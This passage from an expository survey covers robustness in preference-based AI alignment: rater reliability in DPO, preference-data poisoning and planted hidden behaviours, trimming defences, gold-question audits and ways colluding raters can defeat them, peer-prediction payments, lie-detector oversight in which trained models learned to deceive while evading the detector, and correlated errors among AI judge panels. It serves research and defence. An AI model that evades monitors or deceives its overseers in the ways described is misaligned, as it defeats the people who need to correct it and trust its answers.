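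Language model developers often skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains the model to give preferred answers more probability and rejected ones less, relative to a *reference policy*, usually the model before this training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate raters' reliability before running DPO. For each possible true preference ("A", "B" or "tie"), they estimate how often each rater reports each of the three. They use these rates to infer the true preference for each pair of answers, and alternate between the two estimates until both settle.

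Pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight in training. A unanimous vote gets the most weight, and an evenly divided one gets half a unit. Ordinary DPO would treat a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote as equally certain. Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, this method needs several raters to judge the same pair. The sign ambiguity also remains, because swapping A and B in all the true preferences, and in every rater's rates to match, leaves the data equally probable.

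### When nobody knows who made a comparison

If developers don't know which rater made each comparison, they can't learn whose verdicts to reverse. They can only assume that at most a share ε of the comparisons is false. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies this case when the dataset is complete before training starts. The attacker sees all N comparisons and may then change up to εN of them, including both the items compared and the verdicts.

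An attacker who sees the data before corrupting it is more dangerous. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons of the same two answers, and 70 favour the better one. The attacker can produce an even split by reversing 20 of those 70, which is 20% of the dataset. Hostile raters who always vote for the worse answer would have to make up about 29% of the panel to do the same, because some of them replace honest raters who would have chosen it anyway.

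Even a smaller attack causes an error that no method can remove. With ε = 10%, a record of 60 to 40 could have started as 70 to 30 or as 50 to 50. The reward gap could therefore be 0.85 or zero, and there is no way to tell which from the record. Halving ε roughly halves the range of possibilities, so in general the smallest achievable error is proportional to ε.

To estimate the reward, Mandal and colleagues use *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which looks for the reward that best explains some subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so their algorithm repeats two steps until the fit stops improving:

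1. Keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons that are most probable under the current reward.
2. Fit the reward again using only those comparisons.

Because the attacker may also have altered the items, the algorithm first removes comparisons with suspiciously extreme features.

Trimming discards improbable comparisons, which aren't always the false ones. In the record of 60 to 40, it drops ten votes for the worse answer and leaves 60 to 30. The fitted gap is then 0.69, much closer to the true 0.85 than the 0.41 from the full record. But an attacker might exaggerate the gap by turning a record of 70 to 30 into one of 80 to 20. Trimming then leaves 80 to 10 and a gap of 2.08, which is further from the truth than the untrimmed 1.39. Trimming has more evidence to use when the dataset compares many related items, because a false verdict about one pair may then conflict with honest verdicts about others.

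### How the error depends on coverage

A limit on the total number of false comparisons doesn't restrict where they occur. Suppose 500 of 100,000 comparisons concern medicines. With ε = 1%, an attacker can change 1,000 comparisons, enough to alter all 500 about medicines. The guarantees therefore also need an assumption about *coverage*, which is how well the clean comparisons represent the behaviour that developers want to judge.

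Mandal and colleagues prove error bounds under three such assumptions. The error is how much worse the trained system does, by the true reward, than the best system or a chosen target system. The table shows how the bounds change with ε if every other factor equals 1:

| Coverage of the clean data | Bound grows as | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary enough in every direction | ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
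| Comparisons cover the target system's behaviour, by two different measures | √ε | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Comparisons cover the target system's behaviour, by one measure | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The first bound is almost proportional to ε when ε is tiny, but at ε = 1% it is hardly better than √ε. It also requires coverage of at least 5ε in the least-covered direction, which rules out cases like the 500 comparisons about medicines. The two weaker assumptions allow gaps in the data as long as the target system's behaviour is well represented. Under these assumptions, the algorithm keeps every reward that explains the data almost as well as the best fit, and looks for behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of them.

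The √ε bound also grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of features that determine the reward. Rewards can be as large as √d, so even with all hidden constants set to 1, the bound is useful only if ε is below about 1/d². With 1,000 features, that is one false comparison in a million. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations of an agent moving around a grid, and left open how corruption affects real language models.

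The same rates hold when several agents learn together, each from its own column of preferences. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, require ε to be below one half. They prove a bound nearly proportional to ε under full coverage, and a √ε bound when the data cover only an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone) and departures from it by a single agent.

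The anchor in all these results consists of a limit on ε and a coverage condition on the data before the attack. An attacker who can alter items as well as verdicts can make a neglected subject look well covered, so developers need to know something about how the comparisons were collected.

### How much false data it takes

Two theoretical papers study how many false comparisons an attacker needs to make a system adopt a chosen policy. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who add comparisons to a clean dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider attackers who reverse existing verdicts. According to their summary of the earlier paper, the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

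For reversed verdicts in DPO, Yang and colleagues prove a simple minimum. Let G be the total pull that the clean data would exert on the model if it had already adopted the attacker's policy. They measure this as the length of the gradient at that point. Reversing one verdict changes the pull by at most 2β, where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. To cancel the pull completely, an attacker must therefore reverse at least

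G/(2β)

verdicts. The total pull is a sum over comparisons, so doubling a dataset with more of the same kind roughly doubles this minimum. The result assumes a simple class of models in which the log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features.

Small attacks on large datasets have succeeded in experiments, contrary to what these results suggest. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of comparisons was enough to plant a harmful hidden behaviour through DPO, and another experiment in which reversing 0.3% of the verdicts was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack that made a model's answers noticeably longer with little effect on its other behaviour. It also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoning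 grew log-linearly with the poisoned share. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 10%.

The number of honest comparisons covering the attacker's target probably explains most of the difference. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour in general has to overcome all the honest comparisons in the dataset, but one who targets a narrow subject, or a rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, has to overcome only the relevant ones. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a hostile share of 0.5% is 500 comparisons. If all 500 concern a subject with only 50 honest comparisons, the hostile share on that subject is 91%. For a trigger phrase that no honest comparison contains, it is 100%.

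A model can also learn a false preference well without its behaviour changing as much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers used DPO to train two language models on data in which 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative attitude towards AI. The share of those pairs in which the model favoured the poisoned answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other. In answers to new prompts, the attitude became more common only to a limited extent. The researchers suggest that DPO may teach a model to rate one answer above another without making either likely. Scores on a standard benchmark still improved, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have had no warning.

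### What the reference policy protects

Part of the resistance to poisoning comes from the reference policy. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal result satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = [μ(A)/μ(B)] × exp(ΔR/β),

where π is the trained model and μ is the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A, a safe answer, 99 times the probability of B, a harmful one, and poisoned comparisons have taught the reward model that B is better by 0.85. With β = 0.5, A is still about 18 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, B becomes about 50 times as likely as A.

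Nika and colleagues found that the number of comparisons an attacker needs depends on the strength of this penalty and on the distance between the reference policy and the attacker's target. Their results also suggest that DPO stays nearer the reference policy under attack than methods that learn a separate reward model, increasingly so as the target gets further away. A reference policy can therefore act as an anchor, but only for behaviour it already gets right. The penalty holds back honest corrections as well as false ones, and if the reference policy itself came from untrusted data, the penalty helps preserve any harm already there.

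### Defences for direct preference optimization

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that needs only an upper limit K on the number of reversed verdicts. It uses the same property as their minimum for attackers. In their class of models, reversing a verdict changes the gradient by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers have very different features. This amount doesn't depend on which answer the rater preferred, so a developer can calculate it from possibly corrupted data before training.

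The defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage if someone had reversed them, without identifying which ones are false. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons and an attacker can reverse 100 of them. Reversing any one of 100 particular comparisons would change the total gradient by 1.5, while reversing any one of the other 900 would change it by 0.2. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.15. If trimming removes the 100 high-influence comparisons, the attacker can shift the average by at most 100 × 0.2/900, or about 0.02.

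But trimming also discards 100 comparisons that may all have been honest. Yang and colleagues give an explicit limit on the resulting bias, which is 0.17 in this example. The total guarantee is then 0.19, worse than the 0.15 without any defence. The guarantee is worse in general, because their explicit limit always includes the full amount that an attacker could have achieved against ordinary DPO, plus further terms. The actual bias can be much smaller than the limit, but the case for trimming rests on experiments.

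In the main experiments, the researchers trained small models on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the verdicts reversed. They chose 30% as a severe test, not as an estimate of real attacks. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean data, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. When the attacker had reversed the comparisons with the most influence, the results were:

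| Method | Divergence from the clean model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Soft version of Trim-K | 0.064 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 |

This attack affects exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes, so it shows the defence at its best. The gains were much smaller against an attack designed to produce a particular policy. Every method in that test included an additional penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ordinary DPO with this penalty had a divergence of 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118, an improvement of less than a tenth, and adding the soft version lowered it to 0.123.

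On three datasets, the versions with the additional penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the verdicts were false. With fewer false verdicts, losing honest data and keeping the model closer to the reference policy could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, but setting K too high makes the developer discard more good comparisons than necessary. Since the method receives no clean verdicts, the developer needs another source for a realistic value of K, such as a trusted reviewer's check of a random sample.

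## Gold labels, audits and payments for honesty

The overseer can also use a trusted reviewer's answers to test each rater separately. The usual method is to mix *gold questions*, whose answers the overseer already trusts, into the ordinary work without identifying them. Each rater then gets a score that doesn't depend on the other raters' answers.

### How many gold questions a test needs

Suppose every question has two options, a good rater is right 90% of the time and a guesser is right half the time. With 13 gold questions and a pass mark of 10, the good rater fails 3.4% of the time and the guesser passes 4.6% of the time. No shorter test keeps both error rates below 5%. With 25 questions and a pass mark of 19, both error rates fall below 1%. Small differences in skill take many more questions to detect. Telling a 90%-accurate rater from an 80%-accurate one, with 5% error rates, takes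 about 130.

These numbers hold only if raters treat gold questions like any others. A hostile rater who recognises them can answer them honestly, lie on everything else and get an excellent score. Raters who share their questions can often work out which ones are gold, because an overseer with few trusted answers has to reuse them. Suppose each rater gets 13 questions from a pool of 50 gold ones and 87 from a pool of 100,000 ordinary ones, and twenty raters compare their lists. A gold question on one rater's list has a 99.7% chance of appearing on another's, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary question. The group can therefore answer honestly whenever a question appears on more than one list and lie on the rest.

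Testing raters only at the start has a similar weakness, since students who grade carefully to pass a screening test may have no reason to keep doing so afterwards. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, credit this point to David Evans of the online education company Udacity.

An audit avoids both problems because the overseer waits until the answers are in, then picks some at random for an expert to check. The manager in adversarial crowdsourcing similarly rates items last. But if 1,000 raters have all judged different items, checking 13 answers from each takes 13,000 expert judgments, compared with 50 for the gold pool.

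### Estimating error rates without gold answers

Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key in 1979. In their model each item has one true answer, and each rater k has a table of probabilities

π_k(j, l) = P(rater k reports l, given that the true answer is j).

The model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Fitting it means alternating between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates, as Huang, Zong and colleagues do before running DPO.

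A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three raters answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Let a, b and c be the raters' margins over guessing, where a rater with accuracy p has a margin of 2p − 1. The first two raters agree with probability (1 + ab)/2, and the other pairs follow the same pattern, so

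ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32, bc = 0.24, and a² = (ab × ac)/bc = 0.64.

The first rater's margin is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. Either the three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and every true answer is reversed. This is the sign ambiguity from reward learning. Three possible answers can be relabeled in six ways, and four in 24.

To choose between the two possible labellings, people usually assume that raters tend to be right, often by using the majority vote as the first guess. But a majority vote can be wrong more often than right even when most raters are honest. With three honest raters who are right 70% of the time and two liars who are always wrong, the majority is right only 34% of the time. A fit that starts from that majority vote ends up with estimates of 100% accuracy for the liars and 30% for the honest raters. Outside knowledge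 about the items can help instead. For example, if the overseer knows that "harmless" is the more common true answer, only one of the two labellings fits.

### Paying raters to agree

Perhaps an overseer could do without an answer key by paying raters in a way that rewards honesty. *Peer prediction* pays each rater according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Nolan Miller and colleagues, and identifies Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme as the first to use several tasks per rater.

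Paying raters whenever they match doesn't work, because they can all say "good" every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the agreement that would be expected by chance. In the simplest version, the payment for two raters grading essays works like this:

1. Take an essay that both raters graded. Each earns one point if their verdicts match.
2. Take another essay that only the first rater graded, and a third that only the second rater graded. Each loses one point if those two verdicts match.

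Suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and a rater who reads carefully is right 90% of the time. Two honest raters match on the same essay if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. On different essays they match half the time, so the average payment is 0.32. (The formula printed in the paper gives half this amount, because its derivation drops a factor of two.)

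| First rater | Second rater | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Guesses | Honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "good" | Always says "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reverses honest verdicts | Honest | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |
| Reverses honest verdicts | Reverses honest verdicts | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |

If the other raters are honest, a rater does best by reading carefully and telling the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that no other equilibrium pays more if raters can't tell in advance how each essay will count and can coordinate only through their judgments of quality.

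### When a shared lie pays as well as the truth

In the last row of the table, raters who all reverse their verdicts earn exactly as much as raters who all tell the truth, which is a problem for oversight. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this strategy unnatural and risky. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, also doubt that it matters in practice, because it takes coordination and brings no extra pay.

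That is reasonable for raters who only want money. But Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude people with a stake in the verdict from their model, such as a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. A hostile group has such a stake. If each rater's partner is chosen at random and a share φ of raters reverse their verdicts, an honest rater earns 0.32(1 − 2φ) on average and a reverser earns −0.32(1 − 2φ). Once reversers are a majority, lying pays better than honesty. Peer prediction therefore needs an honest majority too, and even then, a rater who gains more from a false verdict than they lose in pay still has reason to lie.

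A few trusted raters do less to deter reversed answers than to deter guessing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if a rater has any chance of being paired with a trusted one, a large enough payment makes it worthwhile to stop guessing, even if everyone else guesses. But suppose a tenth of partners are trusted and everyone else reverses their answers. A reverser then earns 0.26 on average, while one who switches to honesty earns −0.26, so no reverser has a reason to switch.

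With more than two possible grades, raters can sometimes earn more by being vague. Suppose there are four equally common grades, and two honest raters choose the same grade 54% of the time. They would match 25% of the time by chance, so they earn the difference, 0.29. If they report grades 1 and 2 as "1" and grades 3 and 4 as "4", they might match 86% of the time against 50% by chance, and earn 0.36. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. They found that the condition that rules out such gains held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with four or five.

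Their remedy, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, also gives credit when raters report different grades that tend to occur together. Honest raters in the example would then earn 0.36 too, and no strategy would pay more. But the payment designer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out. Shnayder and colleagues show that the designer can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks.

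*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, using it to evaluate and train them without a stronger model as judge. The paper finds the method resistant to deception, but the theorems cover one participant who deceives alone, and collusion is left largely to future research.

### Spot checks and flat pay

Raters can also coordinate on an irrelevant feature that is easy to see. Suppose half the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and all the raters call long essays good and short ones bad. They always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50, compared with 0.32 for reading carefully.

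*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. If a payment scheme uses only the raters' reports and doesn't rely on advance knowledge of how their judgments are distributed, there are always situations in which raters earn more by reporting a cue that takes little effort to check than by working carefully. The scheme can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

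They propose something simpler. The overseer checks a random share p of verdicts against trusted ones, pays for agreement on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose the trusted grader is also right 90% of the time, a point is worth $1, and reading an essay carefully costs a rater 2 cents' worth of effort. Careful reading raises the average payment for a checked essay from zero to 32 cents, so it is worthwhile if

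0.32p > 0.02, or p > 6.25%.

This holds whatever the other raters do. If the overseer replaces flat pay for the unchecked essays with peer prediction, a group that rates by length earns 0.50(1 − p) per essay, while an honest group earns 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30. The group then earns more by being honest only if p is above 40%, so the overseer must check more than six times as many essays as with flat pay. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, none of the peer-prediction schemes of this kind that they knew of reduces the number of checks needed.

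Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at scale. The disagreement is partly about what the rewards cost. Gao and colleagues assume that the overseer can hand out rewards freely, which is true of grades and points. If the overseer checks only one essay in a thousand, a point must be worth at least $62.50 to justify 2 cents of effort, and few paid raters would accept fines that large.

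Spot checks are still a better basis for pay than agreement among raters, because a group can't change the trusted answers by colluding. But at the 6.25% rate, a false verdict costs a rater about 4 cents on average, so anyone who gains more than that from it will lie. The overseer also has to remove raters who fail too many checks, which works only if their identities are verified.

### Paying for data without a validation set

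Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, study the same problem for whole datasets, such as those of hospitals that jointly train a model to predict heart disease. A mediator holds a validation set T that the hospitals never see, and values a dataset D at

log P(T given D) − log P(T).

This measures how much D helps the model predict the hidden cases. A hospital's real data are its best guide to what those cases look like, so changing the data lowers the value it can expect. If the mediator pays each hospital only for its own dataset, each hospital does best by submitting its real data, whatever the others submit.

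Sim and colleagues also want to pay less for data that duplicate what others provide. Each payment then depends on everyone's data, and honesty is a hospital's best strategy only if it expects the others to be honest. A mediator without a validation set cannot avoid this condition, because it has to hold back part of each hospital's data to score the other hospitals. Each score therefore depends on whether the other hospitals were honest. The payments are also less fair, because two hospitals that contribute equally can receive different amounts.

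The proofs assume that all the hospitals accept the same statistical model and that each submits only one dataset. When the researchers added enough noise to the outcomes in the hidden validation data, a hospital could sometimes earn more by submitting noisy or incomplete data than by submitting its real data.

### Letting a lie detector choose what experts review

Random checks spend most of the expert's time on answers that were fine. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a way to concentrate on suspicious ones, called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The untrusted source here is the language model, and the cheap raters are merely easy to fool:

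1. Experts label a small set of the model's answers as truthful or deceptive. In the main experiments this was 5% of a dataset of about 65,000 examples.
2. Developers use those labels to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
3. The detector scores the remaining answers. Experts review the ones it flags, and cheap raters review the rest.
4. The developers train the model on the resulting preferences.

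The researchers simulated both kinds of rater. A lie that escaped the detector beat the truthful answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beat it 12% of the time, so a model can gain by lying if it avoids detection. With models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning sometimes produced models that deceived in more than 85% of answers while evading the detector. Training this way produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. DPO, which doesn't let the model try out new answers during training, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

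*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning experiments with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, the share of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Some of this drop came from the larger models being less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. Their reward models were, if anything, better at learning the cheap raters' preference for undetected lies.

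The savings depend on how often the detector flags honest answers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are lies and the detector is set to catch 90% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at that catch rate, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers, so experts would review about 1,200 answers. With Qwen models and a detector trained on a different dataset, the rate was at least 43%, so experts would review about 43,500 answers or more.

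A variant called SOLiD-Defer saves labor by rejecting every flagged answer without review. It kept undetected deception about as low as the full method, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the honest answers. But the study didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities, and rejecting that many honest answers could plausibly do some harm. The lies in these experiments were also easy to identify, since each contradicted information in the prompt. In real use, an expert might not be able to tell whether a flagged answer is a lie.

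### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the right answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from labels that only rule out wrong answers.

Suppose each question has K possible answers and a specialist rules out one wrong answer, chosen uniformly at random. The specialist never rules out the AI's answer if it is correct, and does so with probability 1/(K − 1) if it is wrong. The AI's error rate is therefore K − 1 times the share of questions on which specialists rule out its answer. If there are five options and specialists rule out the AI's answer on 5% of questions, its error rate is about 4 × 5% = 20%.

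These labels carry less information than full answers, so in this example the overseer needs 4.75 times as many for an equally precise estimate. The ratio falls towards four as the AI's accuracy rises. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also combines these labels with a few full answers, and uses them to improve an AI system as well as to grade it.

The estimate depends on which specialists are available. If the AI's mistakes are mostly neurological and the hospital has only cardiologists, hardly any mistakes match a ruled-out option, and the AI looks better than it is. False labels do more damage than usual because the formula multiplies them. If 2% of the labels wrongly rule out the correct answer, an AI that is right 80% of the time appears to be right only 74% of the time.

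### Who certifies the gold

All these methods treat somebody's answers as correct, so mistakes in those answers count against good raters. If a tenth of the gold answers are wrong, the 90%-accurate rater in the first example fails the 13-question test 19% of the time instead of 3.4%. An overseer can reduce such mistakes on questions of fact by consulting better sources, but when the question is how harmful an answer is, it is less clear what would count as a mistake.

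Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings of this kind don't reflect stable opinions. They compared the scores the same person gave to identical or very similar material in two public datasets of human feedback. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Such inconsistencies also occurred among people who had passed attention checks.

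Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, so their errors didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Even if no rater is hostile, a developer who uses majority verdicts as gold labels would get different labels for those prompts depending on whether the most inconsistent raters were included.

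The consistent raters may still have been wrong, since someone who calls everything extremely harmful is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who consistently interpret a term such as "helpful" differently from everyone else. They also leave open whether filtering raters leads to better reward models.

One response is to let experts write the gold answers. There is a good case for this when a judgment of harm depends on facts. A nuclear engineer can see that the two reactor requests are for the same thing, so they should get the same score. Expert panels can also publish their reasons for others to challenge. The 18.6% figure suggests that a simple majority of raters is hardly a neutral alternative.

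But factual knowledge, such as how reactors work, isn't enough to decide how much risk is acceptable, or whether a chatbot should stay neutral when someone asks if a celebrity is a good role model. On questions like these, a gold test treats disagreement as incompetence. A careful rater with a different but settled view on 30% of the gold questions would fail the 13-question test about 70% of the time. As with a biased manager, the raters who remain mostly share the experts' views, so their agreement looks like independent evidence that the experts were right.

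On contested values, it seems better to test whether each rater gives the same answer when asked twice, and to keep in the data any disagreements that persist. This protects less well against hostile raters, since liars can be as consistent as honest raters.

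## Panels of AI judges and errors they share

Expert time is scarce, so developers often have several AI models judge a piece of work and take the majority verdict. Counting each judge as a separate source can be a mistake. If nine judges are copies of one hostile model, then f is 9, even if each copy has its own account and key. If the model is honest but has a blind spot, all nine copies have it. Choosing models from different companies reduces both risks, but those models have often learned from much of the same text and can still make the same mistakes.

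### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose k judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

With independent judges it would be σ²/k, so the panel reduces noise only as much as

k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive this formula for AI judges from a standard result in survey sampling. Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. More judges hardly help, because k_eff can never exceed 1/ρ:

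| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures shared errors among AI judges most directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. Across three datasets, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

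On the hardest dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. Better ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

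All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the hardest dataset. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. An overseer who sends only disputed items to an expert will therefore miss many errors, and should have some unanimous verdicts checked too. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because people read many of the sentences in the datasets differently, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

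Models also make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't identify which model was right.

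The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three AI models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting. Two people who both give a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen make the same error, even if 70% was the best possible estimate.

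AI judges also favour models that share their mistakes, because they mark those mistakes as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

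Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Capable models also make fewer mistakes, so shared mistakes aren't necessarily becoming more common overall, but another model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

### What a correlation leaves out

The effective number describes how well averaging reduces noise. It doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right, or how often every judge is wrong. Suppose two panels of three judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

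| Questions on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| all three judges are right | 70 | 60 |
| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 30 |
| exactly two are wrong | 30 | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 10 |

If the judges in each panel share these errors equally, every judge is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on 10. The correlation between two judges' errors is therefore 0.375 in both panels, and each panel is equivalent to 1.7 independent judges. But the majority is right 70% of the time in panel A and 90% in panel B. A unanimous verdict is always right in panel A, but wrong one time in seven in panel B.

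Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a larger group fails together. That rate matters because no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right when they are all wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the whole 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction.

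### Honest validators who approve the wrong action

When judges can authorise actions, the number that make the same mistake at once matters more than the average correlation between their errors. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of an operator who wants to let a software account change a live system. Several AI validators check the request against the rules. Each follows the protocol and signs one vote, and enough approve the change, but it breaks a security rule that they all misjudged.

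An earlier proposal by deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, would carry the classical requirement n ≥ 3f + 1 over to AI components. But that requirement assumes that every source outside the f hostile ones checks actions correctly. He and Yu therefore add two numbers:

- e is the largest number of honest validators that will approve the same invalid action.
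- u is the largest number of honest votes that will be unusable when an action is valid, because the validator wrongly rejects it, abstains or answers too late.

An action goes ahead if at least q of the n validators approve it. The threshold q has to meet three conditions.

**Validity.** An invalid action can get f approvals from hostile validators and e from mistaken ones. To block it, the threshold must be higher than their sum:

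q > f + e.

**Agreement.** Two conflicting actions must not both be approved. As with the quorums described earlier, any two groups of q validators must share more than f members, so that at least one of them is honest and won't approve both actions. They share at least 2q − n, which gives

2q > n + f.

Shared mistakes don't affect this condition, because a mistaken validator still signs only one of the two.

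**Progress.** Hostile validators may refuse to vote, and u honest votes may be unusable. The remaining votes must be enough to approve a valid action:

q ≤ n − f − u.

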